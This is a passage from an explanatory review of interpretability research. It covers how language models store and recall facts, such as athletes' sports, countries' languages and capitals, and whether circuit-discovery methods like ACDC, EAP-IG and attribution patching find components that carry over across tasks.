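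They used an existing automated tool, ACDC, mainly on GPT-2 medium. ACDC sets each connection between components to zero in turn and discards those whose removal barely lowers the probability of the right answer. They built one circuit for each kind of fact and ran it alone on new prompts. The scores below are the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens.

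| Kind of knowledge | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Country and its language | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark and its country | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country and its capital | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Occupation and stereotyped gender | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Fruit and its inside color | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout, so the search did better than chance. The circuits and the full model have similar average scores, but this is misleading because some circuits do much worse than the model and others do much better. Yao and colleagues suggest that the better ones leave out components that add noise. But outperforming the model is a bad sign in a circuit, as is a faithfulness score above 1. For capitals, the full model never had the right answer in its top ten, so that row is uninformative.

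Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) give another reason for caution in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They found that circuits from patching methods, including ACDC, often performed close to chance when the rest of the model was deleted. Yao and colleagues' circuits did better, but on a lenient test that only required the correct answer to rank in the top ten.

The components in the French example fit the account of Geva and colleagues fairly well. One head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and writes related words. Another in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". After MLP layer 17, "French" is the leading candidate. The second head's attention pattern resembles that of a name mover, but Yao and colleagues classify it as an extraction head because it writes the answer rather than the country. They also saw the answer rise gradually through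 the early and middle layers instead of appearing at one late extraction step.

Yao and colleagues also used their circuits to examine what ROME does. In one case, after ROME had written in the answer "Intel", a head that had been copying the word "controller" from the subject began to extract "Intel" instead. The edited model also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server. Yao and colleagues suggest that such edits may add a strong signal to the circuit without changing the stored fact, which would help explain why the edits work at so many layers.

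In another case, GPT-2 medium gave the wrong answer to "The official currency of Malaysia is called". Both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up by the middle layers, and a head in layer 15 then selected "Malaysian". An overseer would want to catch errors at this point, when the right answer is present but the model is about to give a different one. Yao and colleagues analyzed an error they already knew about and did not test whether the same pattern could flag wrong answers in advance.

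## Which sport an athlete plays: tracing a fact lookup to the neurons

The studies of factual recall described so far mostly treat an MLP layer, or several adjacent ones, as a single unit. They show that early MLP layers add stored information to a subject's last token, but not how. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain how the individual neurons in these layers turn an athlete's name into a sport.

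### From a name to a sport

The researchers chose to study facts because models benefit from compressing them. A model can finish learning a copying task like indirect object identification, but there are always more facts to learn. The researchers guessed that a model like GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons. If so, the model must store each fact across many neurons and use each neuron for many facts. This makes circuit analysis difficult, since it usually works by finding a few important components and ignoring the rest.

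Facts about people are especially hard to look up. Adam Smith shares a first name with Adam Driver and a surname with Will Smith, so a model usually can't attach a fact to one token of a name and has to combine the tokens. Sports were convenient to study because many athletes play each one.

The Google DeepMind team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that did the task well, with prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A preceding example about Tiger Woods and golf showed the model what kind of answer to give without favoring any of the sports under study. From a larger list, the team kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. A weaker filter would have let in more lucky guesses, because random guessing among three sports is right a third of the time.

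They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for Mary and John. Only a few attention heads wrote the sport at the last position. The most important was head 20 of layer 16, which mostly attends to the last token of the name, and the next five relied heavily on its output. By multiplying this head's weights by the model's output weights for the three sports, the team got a linear readout for the residual stream at any layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, this readout needed no training examples.

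The resulting circuit has three stages. Attention layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the athlete's name at its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. This agrees with the three-step account by Geva and colleagues. The readout lost little accuracy when the input was only the name, which shows that the lookup hardly depends on the question.

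The table shows how often the circuit still gave the right sport as the team cut away more of the model. The first five rows are cumulative.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Everything (athletes selected for correct answers) | 100 |
| Linear readout in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98 |
| Only the name as input, and no attention after layer 1 | 94 |
| No MLP layers after layer 6 | 85 |
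| No MLP layer 1 | 81 |
| Fully simplified circuit, for two-token names only | 86 |

The last row uses a different set of athletes, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. For these names, the first stage reduces to adding two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. That leaves a stack of five MLP layers to explain. The stack has about 50,000 neurons, receives this sum and produces one of three sports.

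Up to this point, the method carried over well from copying to stored knowledge. The team had isolated the lookup and identified its inputs and outputs, with a modest loss of accuracy. Researchers studying the indirect object circuit could stop at this stage because the interesting computation happened outside the MLP layers.

### Two guesses about the neurons

The lookup can't just add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. A single neuron can handle this by computing a logical AND, for example

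$$\max(0,\; \text{first name is Michael} + \text{surname is Jordan} - 1)$$

where each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. One such neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but very wasteful.

The Google DeepMind team therefore tested a version that needs fewer neurons, called *single-step detokenization*. Each neuron would respond to several athletes, and each athlete would activate a different combination of neurons. Every active neuron would add all the facts about its athletes directly to the residual stream. Facts about the right athlete would add up, while the rest would be noise that mostly cancels out.

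If this were right, the five layers would work in parallel, without using one another's results. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, performance dropped significantly, especially when the connections came from layer 2. Hochman and colleagues later found something similar in Llama and Qwen, where a name nearly always had to pass through several layers.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for everything the model knows about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model knew and ablated the neurons one at a time. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost uncorrelated with its importance for another. The only pair of facts with even a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

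A third test asked where the AND happens. For a neuron's activation $a$, the team calculated

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{other Jordans}) - a(\text{other Michaels}) + a(\text{neither})$$

using averages for the last three terms. The result is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. Comparing this quantity just before and just after a neuron's activation function shows whether the neuron computed the AND itself or received it from earlier neurons. Neurons that fed the readout directly had computed only about 23 percent of the total effect themselves, in the median case. The team warned against leaning too hard on such a complicated measure, but all three tests point against a single step.

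Their other hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, has two stages. Early layers would scramble each name into a code that resembles no other name's code, even if the names share a token, and later layers would match the codes to facts. In the strict version, the scrambling layers would contain no knowledge of athletes. That version is also wrong, because a probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, when it should have stayed poor until the lookup began. Even layers 1 and 2 produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

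A looser version may be partly right. To measure scrambling, the team compared the average MLP output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If a layer only adds the names' contributions, the two averages are identical. On a scale where 1 means that the swapped names are no closer than unrelated ones, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for layers with randomized weights. So the layers scramble names more than randomized layers do, but they also do other things, and the team found no way to confirm or rule out the looser version.

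They did find one fairly interpretable neuron, in layer 5. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in about 89 percent of random pairs. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which amounts to lowering the probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 percent. However, the neuron was partly amplifying a baseball signal that was already there, and it was also active on unrelated text, including "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". This neuron alone does not explain how the model gets from a name to baseball.

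### Does memorization have steps to find?

After these failures, the Google DeepMind team argued that they might have been looking for something that does not exist. They define a *pure memorization* task as one in which known examples do not help predict the answers to new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team.

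The argument distinguishes *microfeatures*, which pick out one example or a few very similar ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"), from *macrofeatures*, which many examples share (such as "the first name is George"). If a macrofeature available at the start helped to predict the answer, the model could use it to make better guesses about new athletes, and the task would not be pure memorization. So in a pure memorization task, the only useful starting features are microfeatures. Intermediate layers can hold weighted mixtures of them, such as three parts LeBron James to one part Aaron Judge, but these mixtures need not correspond to any concept a person would recognize. The network therefore amounts to a lookup table, and explaining it fully requires writing out the whole table.

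This is a good reason not to expect readable steps, but it doesn't prove there are none. A network could still use one neuron per person, though efficiency makes such a scheme unlikely for every fact. The 2026 study *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found that a few early neurons sometimes do act as an access point for one entity. Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of integers. Those networks were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers controlled all the data.

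Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorization. The team's example of a mixed case is the English plural, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. Athletes' sports are mixed too. A probe given only the summed name tokens, before any lookup, was right about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Some surnames are rare enough to identify a sport, and the cultural origin of a name may offer a clue. But the probe's accuracy is well below the simplified circuit's 86 percent, so recalling an athlete's sport must be mostly memorization.

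Other facts in this literature seem easier to guess. "German" is a reasonable guess for Angela Merkel's mother tongue from her name alone, and "French" resembles "France". GPT-2 medium gave Malaysia's currency as "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit", apparently applying a rule of thumb where it needed a memorized exception. The team agrees that it is reasonable to look for the features behind such rules where they help. A circuit found for these facts may therefore explain how the model guesses without explaining how it recalls what it memorized.

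The argument is even weaker for beliefs that a model infers from other facts. Someone who knows that a player belongs to the Lakers can work out the sport, even if they have never heard of the player. Because this inference generalizes, useful macrofeatures exist, and a network that makes the inference should represent some of them, though researchers may still fail to find them. Nanda and colleagues limit their account to recognizing an entity and recalling its attributes, and say that recall in several steps, or of facts with a richer structure, may work differently. Many beliefs that concern overseers, such as whether a user is lying or whether a plan would be detected, must be inferred from the situation rather than looked up in a table.

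Even for pure memorization, the argument applies only to the steps inside the lookup, because a simple linear readout can recover the sport by layer 6. The team therefore recommends treating early MLP layers like the table that converts tokens to vectors, and studying what their output represents and how later layers use it. This would help an overseer who wants to know which sport the model associates with a name. It is less helpful for listing everything the model has stored, because a readout finds only the attributes someone thought to look for.

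In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had contributed to a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

### Recall as a sum

The athlete study compares only three sports, so it doesn't explain why the model answers with a sport at all. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied both how a model selects the kind of answer and how it selects the correct one, mainly in the same Pythia model. They point out that the indirect object study had a similar gap.

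An attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from each position, so they split each head's contribution to the logits into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a *subject head* if the subject's part was more than ten times as large as the relation's, a *relation head* if the reverse was true, and a *mixed head* otherwise.

Subject heads raise the scores of attributes the model associates with the subject, whether or not they are relevant to the question. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Given a question about a country, relation heads raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Each contribution may favor wrong answers, but the right answer usually has the highest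 total score because both the subject and the relation contribute to it.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with divisibility by 6. A network could memorize which numbers qualify, or it could give one point for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3, then subtract 1.5, so that only numbers with both properties score above zero. Their dataset of facts was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They saw similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

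Under their account, the early layers don't have to single out "basketball" when they process the name, because a loose collection of associations is enough if the relation later favors sports. The account also helps explain why ROME edits work in only one direction, since the route from the Space Needle to Seattle has separate parts from one that starts at Seattle. But subject heads read from a representation that the MLP layers have already filled in, so the sum happens only after the lookup, which remains unexplained.

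Misfiring heads show that a model can retrieve an attribute, and even push it toward the output, when the attribute is irrelevant to the question. An overseer who finds an attribute in a readout therefore can't conclude that it determined the answer.

### The return to neurons

Nanda and colleagues doubted that sparse autoencoders would explain how the lookup works. If the meaningful features in a layer don't line up with its neurons, explaining how the weights produce them may require understanding every neuron in the layer. If a feature does line up with a neuron, one can study that neuron alone. It therefore matters a great deal whether individual neurons are interpretable, and several studies from 2026 argue that they are.

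Arora and colleagues attribute part of the earlier pessimism to a poor comparison. Researchers had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of MLP layers, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. But agreement follows a general rule, so given the argument about memorization, we would expect readable parts there.

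They also traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a neuron in layer 5 that was automatically labeled as being about various places in Texas. Like the baseball neuron, this neuron shows that stored information has appeared, but not how the earlier weights produced it. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

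Cammarata goes further and blames much of the apparent tangle on architecture and weak tools. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, Pythia may have been an unlucky choice, because its neurons lack the gating common in newer models, in which one signal multiplies another. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its activity sparse.

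*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. The sparsity result comes from one Qwen model, where keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The full explanation may therefore keep getting longer as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

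The most direct evidence on facts comes from Shone and Dunlap, who confirm that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron pushes the output toward "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at when the neuron fires might see two unrelated subjects.

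This makes part of the lookup readable, which counts against the idea that everything between a name and a fact is an unreadable mixture, at least for facts whose subjects have related concepts the model can use. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about pure memorization, which already allows for rough early versions of the answer. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. A list of readable contributions also does not yet explain why the weights produce "basketball" for Michael Jordan and not for an invented Michael Duncan, which is the explanation the DeepMind team wanted and the 2026 work has not supplied.

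Neurons may be useful even without an explanation of how the model looks up facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. An overseer could act on that finding without such an explanation.

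## The same circuit search on copying tasks and knowledge questions

The indirect object circuit and the accounts of factual recall mostly come from different models and tests, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what carries over. A few studies have run the same circuit search on several tasks in one model, including some that depend on stored knowledge.

### Two copying tasks and a question about capitals

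*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) addresses a common criticism of circuit analysis. If a model handles every task differently, explaining one task would teach researchers nothing about the next, and a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

They compared the indirect object task with another copying task, Colored Objects. A typical prompt starts with a worked example, then places a different set of objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the search for the indirect object circuit in the larger model and found the same kinds of heads.

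Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 percent) belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes would have about two heads in common. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads at the last position copy one of the candidate answers. The step in between differs. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, the repeated word "pencil" marks the object to look for, and three "content gatherer" heads pass that information on. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the accuracy of guessing among three colors.

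Even without intervention, GPT-2 medium gave the right color only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes.

This is not a practical repair, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colors. Part of the gain was also guaranteed, since the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5 percent, but these heads' direct effect on the output was too small to explain the gain. Instead, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the indirect object circuit. Correctly predicting an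 intervention's effect on one task from an account of another is stronger evidence than a count of shared heads.

Merullo and colleagues also searched for the circuit behind prompts like "The capital of France is", using 200 pairs of countries. Geva and colleagues had found that attention heads extract a stored fact from the subject's position, so Merullo and colleagues expected the mover heads to do this. The capitals circuit consists of nine MLP layers, which build up the representation of the country, and seven heads, which attend to the country and raise the score of its capital. Four of the seven heads are mover heads from the copying circuits, an overlap of 25 percent of all 16 components.

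That figure is not comparable with the 78 percent. The search on the copying tasks covered only attention heads, so the nine MLP layers could not have appeared in both circuits. The 78 percent is the proportion of heads in either circuit that appear in both. By that measure, the capitals circuit and the indirect object circuit share 4 of 32 heads, or about 13 percent. The most informative comparison is probably of only the heads at the final step, where more than half are the same.

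It is less clear that those heads do the same job, because "Paris" is not in the prompt. Either the MLP layers have already put "Paris" at the position of "France" for the head to copy, or the head's own weights supply part of the link. The search cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also compares only two countries' capitals, so a slight preference for Paris over Rome is enough to produce a circuit. Yao and colleagues, who mainly used the same model, found that the right capital was never among the model's ten most likely words on their prompts.

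A fourth task gives some idea of how much overlap to expect between circuits for different tasks. Given a war that began in 1732, the model had to complete the war's final year with a number above 32. Of the 18 components in that circuit, four also appeared in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the indirect object circuit. The capitals circuit therefore overlaps with the copying circuits about as much as this number-comparison circuit does.

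The overlap between the two copying tasks also shrank in larger models. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of the XL heads still worked as mover heads on both tasks, even though they were important for only one. As a model gets more heads that can do the same job, two tasks become less likely to rely on the same ones.

### Parts that every task needs

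Two tasks can share components because they use the same procedure or because they need the same basic machinery, and counting the shared components does not show which. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish these cases by ablating one task's circuit and measuring how much performance fell on other tasks.

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

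- two-digit addition
- logical expressions, such as "true and (false or true)"
- the indirect object task
- CopyColors, a set of multiple-choice questions about the color of an object described in the prompt
- the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions, counted as two tasks

Only the science questions clearly need facts that the prompt leaves out.

Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. The score of a component $c$ is

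$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt, $a_c(x')$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The first factor is how much patching would change the component. The second, the gradient, is how strongly a small change there would affect the answer. Their product is a good estimate only if the effect grows in proportion to the change. Li and Subramani therefore used two refinements. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, and RelP changes the rules for computing the gradient so that the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

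For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10 percent of units as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. They then measured three properties.

*Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

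$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

*Necessity* compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set $R$ of other units, matched in number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R\text{ ablated})-\text{acc}(S\text{ ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The *specificity gap* compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is ablated, then

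$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating any other task's circuit is, on average, just as harmful as ablating the task's own.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (percent) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

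Circuits made of whole components were much the same across examples but had little to do with the particular task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but covered only about 4 percent of what the search found for a typical example. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced values with averages instead of zeros.

The Gemma models show how circuits can overlap heavily without sharing a procedure. The top 10 percent of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 23 components, slightly fewer than its 26 MLP layers. Under EAP-IG, more than nine in ten of the components selected in the Gemma models were MLP layers, so the search returned nearly all the MLP layers for every task. A model that loses that many MLP layers will fail at almost any task. The search even found identical circuits for logical expressions and the indirect object task.

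In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP layers and three attention heads). One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which often means a head is idle. Another attends to the important parts of the prompt, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect object task. A head like this would appear in both circuits for almost any two tasks, including a copying task and a knowledge question.

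The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

Shared components can still reflect a shared procedure. A model may well reuse one method of finding and copying information for many purposes, and the intervention on the inhibition heads is good evidence that GPT-2 medium does so for names and colors. But Merullo and colleagues reported no comparable intervention for capitals, so the four shared heads in that task are much weaker evidence of a shared procedure.

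Reuse can also be low on tasks that don't depend on stored knowledge. When Li and Subramani repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B with sparse features, reuse was 2 to 5 percent on the two science tasks and just as low on logical expressions, compared with 22 percent on the indirect object task and 29 percent on CopyColors. Few neurons might recur across science questions because each question needs different facts, but that wouldn't explain the low reuse on logical expressions, which need no outside facts.

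Even the indirect object task, with its fixed templates, relies on features that change from prompt to prompt. Ablating the features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

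### Choosing a letter or knowing the answer

The science questions seem the most useful part of this comparison because a model needs stored knowledge to answer them, but they also share two steps with CopyColors, where the prompt contains all the necessary information. Each science prompt lists four possible answers and asks for a letter. After working out which answer is right, the model has to find the letter next to it and output that letter, as it does in CopyColors.

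The corrupted prompts make the problem worse. For both ARC and CopyColors, Li and Subramani kept the question and changed only the order of the options. The model reads from left to right, so its internal values are identical in both runs until the options begin. Up to that point, the first factor in the attribution score is zero, so anything the model retrieves while reading the question contributes nothing to the score. By the end of the prompt, both runs depend on the same scientific fact and differ only in which letter goes with it. A search based on this contrast favors components that track the position of the correct option and copy its letter.

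Ablation does not solve this problem, because removing a circuit that only converts a chosen option into a letter will still reduce accuracy to chance.

The component circuits fit this concern. Under RelP, the CopyColors circuits overlapped with the science circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, which Li and Subramani attribute to the shared multiple-choice format. The neuron circuits overlapped very little, but that is weak evidence against a shared letter-choosing mechanism because the circuits differed so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for CopyColors had about 6,900 neurons and the one for ARC Challenge had about 170, so their overlap would have been below 0.03 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

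In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explicitly separated knowing an answer from choosing its letter. They asked how the model identifies the right letter, given that it knows the text of the right answer. This let them use circuit analysis on a large model and a realistic exam, but it left out how the model knows the answer.

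The same gap appears in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that many later studies draw on. *MIB* compares interpretability methods on the indirect object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and ARC. It includes the color questions to test the ability to answer multiple-choice questions separately from knowledge of any subject, and ARC as a more realistic test of basic science.

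One part of the benchmark scores circuit-finding methods by measuring how far faithfulness is from 1 for circuits of many sizes, then averaging these distances, so 0 is the best score. In Gemma 2 2B, a version of EAP-IG scored 0.02 on the color questions and 0.04 on ARC Easy, while random circuits scored 0.68 on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.14 and 0.11. By this standard, the method transferred from a self-contained task to a knowledge-dependent one with almost no loss. But faithfulness here means reproducing the model's preference between the original answer and the answer to the altered prompt. If the alteration only moves the options or changes their letters, a circuit can score well without including the components that supply the scientific knowledge.

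The other part of the benchmark tests whether a chosen set of features represents a particular step in a proposed procedure. For both kinds of multiple-choice question, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first computes the position of the right option and then retrieves the letter there. They test this by copying the features for "position" from one prompt into another. If the features are the right ones, the model should choose the letter at the new position. On ARC Easy, the most successful method trained a set of directions to represent the position. At the best layer, Gemma's answers matched the prediction 88 percent of the time and Llama's matched 84 percent of the time.

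This is a result about how the models answer science questions. However, the proposed procedure treats the step that requires stored knowledge, going from the question to the position of the right answer, as a lookup table. Mueller and colleagues say they deliberately leave out how the model performs this step. To study it, researchers could pair questions that have the same options in the same order but different right answers, so that the two runs require different knowledge. They could also remove the options and ask for the answer itself, as in the capitals task.

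### A network built to copy and to remember

This problem does not arise in the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to copy under one cue and recall under another, because the memorized answer never appears in the prompt. Two prompts can differ only in their first token, the cue.

Makou and colleagues trained ten networks, each with four layers of four attention heads. Seven learned both the copying rule and the memorized rule with at least 99 percent accuracy. They then checked whether the two rules depended on different parts of the network. In six of the seven, ablating all the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized rule, while ablating the MLP layers there impaired the memorized rule but not copying. They ran the circuit search only on these six.

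Circuits found from separate samples of prompts for the same rule were nearly interchangeable. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample's prompts, it kept 0.999 of its accuracy. Circuits for different rules shared few connections (an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone) and did not work on each other's prompts. A circuit for one rule was right on 57.7 percent of the other rule's prompts, and guessing would give about 50 percent because the test compares only the two rules' answers.

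They also measured what the connections specific to one rule contribute to the other. They started with the connections that all the circuits have in common, added those specific to one rule, and calculated

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{gain in accuracy on the other rule}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own rule}}$$

The result was −0.056, so the connections that helped with one rule did not help with the other. In the main experiments, which varied only how common the words in the prompts were, the same measure ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

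A circuit search therefore does not always find overlap between the circuits for two tasks. But the result cannot show how often networks keep copying and recall separate, because Makou and colleagues excluded any network that did not keep them separate.

The toy task also lacks a step that real recall needs. Its memorized rule still worked without any attention heads after the first layer, but in GPT-2 XL, later attention heads have to move the fact to the end of the sentence. GPT-2 medium appears to reuse its mover heads for this step when it recalls capitals. A language model could therefore look facts up with one set of components and deliver them with components it also uses for copying.

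### Reciting memorized text

A model can also reproduce whole passages of its training data from its weights, which worries developers because the passages may contain private or copyrighted material. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) applied EAP-IG to this behavior in GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting the passage. This gave them the point at which a single token determines whether the model continues the memorized text or writes something new.

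From these points, they built two tasks. The first examines the decision to start reciting by contrasting a prompt at the point of divergence with a similar passage that the model has not memorized. The second examines how the model continues after that decision, using the same prompt followed once by the memorized token and once by the token the model prefers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85 percent of the model's performance. The circuits they found had no more than 5 percent of the model's connections.

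Lasy and colleagues found that circuits that could start a recitation could also continue one, but circuits for continuing could not start one. They also tested the circuits on other kinds of text, including computer code, emails and general web pages. Circuits that prevented recitation worked on all of these, while circuits that caused it were more specific to the type of text.

The transfer of the preventive circuits is encouraging for developers who want to stop a model from leaking training data. But disrupting a behavior is easier than producing it. The results of Li and Subramani suggest that interfering with components every task needs would also prevent recitation in any kind of text, so developers would need to test whether a preventive circuit is specific to recitation before relying on it.

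The choice of tokens is another limitation. In several of Lasy and colleagues' examples, the memorized continuation has a full stop where the model's own has "who", after phrases like "is a South Korean fencer". Wikipedia has thousands of short biographies that follow this pattern. A circuit that selects between a full stop and "who" may have more to do with sentence structure than with anything the model has stored about the fencer.

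### Moving a computation to another prompt

Most of the evidence for a component's role comes from tests on the prompts that researchers used to find it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined whether such evidence implies that the component holds something that would work elsewhere. The study applied four tests to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

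- *Necessity:* ablating the head damages the task more than it damages others.
- *Decodability:* a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- *Same-prompt repair:* after the ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- *Cross-prompt transfer:* moving the head's output from a prompt that requires one operation to a prompt that requires another makes the model perform the first operation.

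The tests can disagree, as the task of adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B shows. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. A classifier could identify the kind of task from the outputs of such sets of heads. Restoring the output of the most important of the five heads at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating it. Together, these three results could be taken as evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

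Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition by 1.209, but a control in which both prompts required the same operation produced a larger rise, 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the other prompt, with no sign that it was carrying addition in particular.

No head in the study passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not report formal uncertainty estimates for all of them. A failed transfer could also mean the method was not sensitive enough. The same kind of intervention transferred known task representations into prompts that left the task open, but that is easier than overriding an explicit instruction. In small networks trained on addition and subtraction, the intervention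 could override the instruction in only one of three cases.

The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object task passed the fourth test. Their outputs reversed the model's preference when they came from prompts with the names in the opposite order, but not when they came from prompts with unrelated names.

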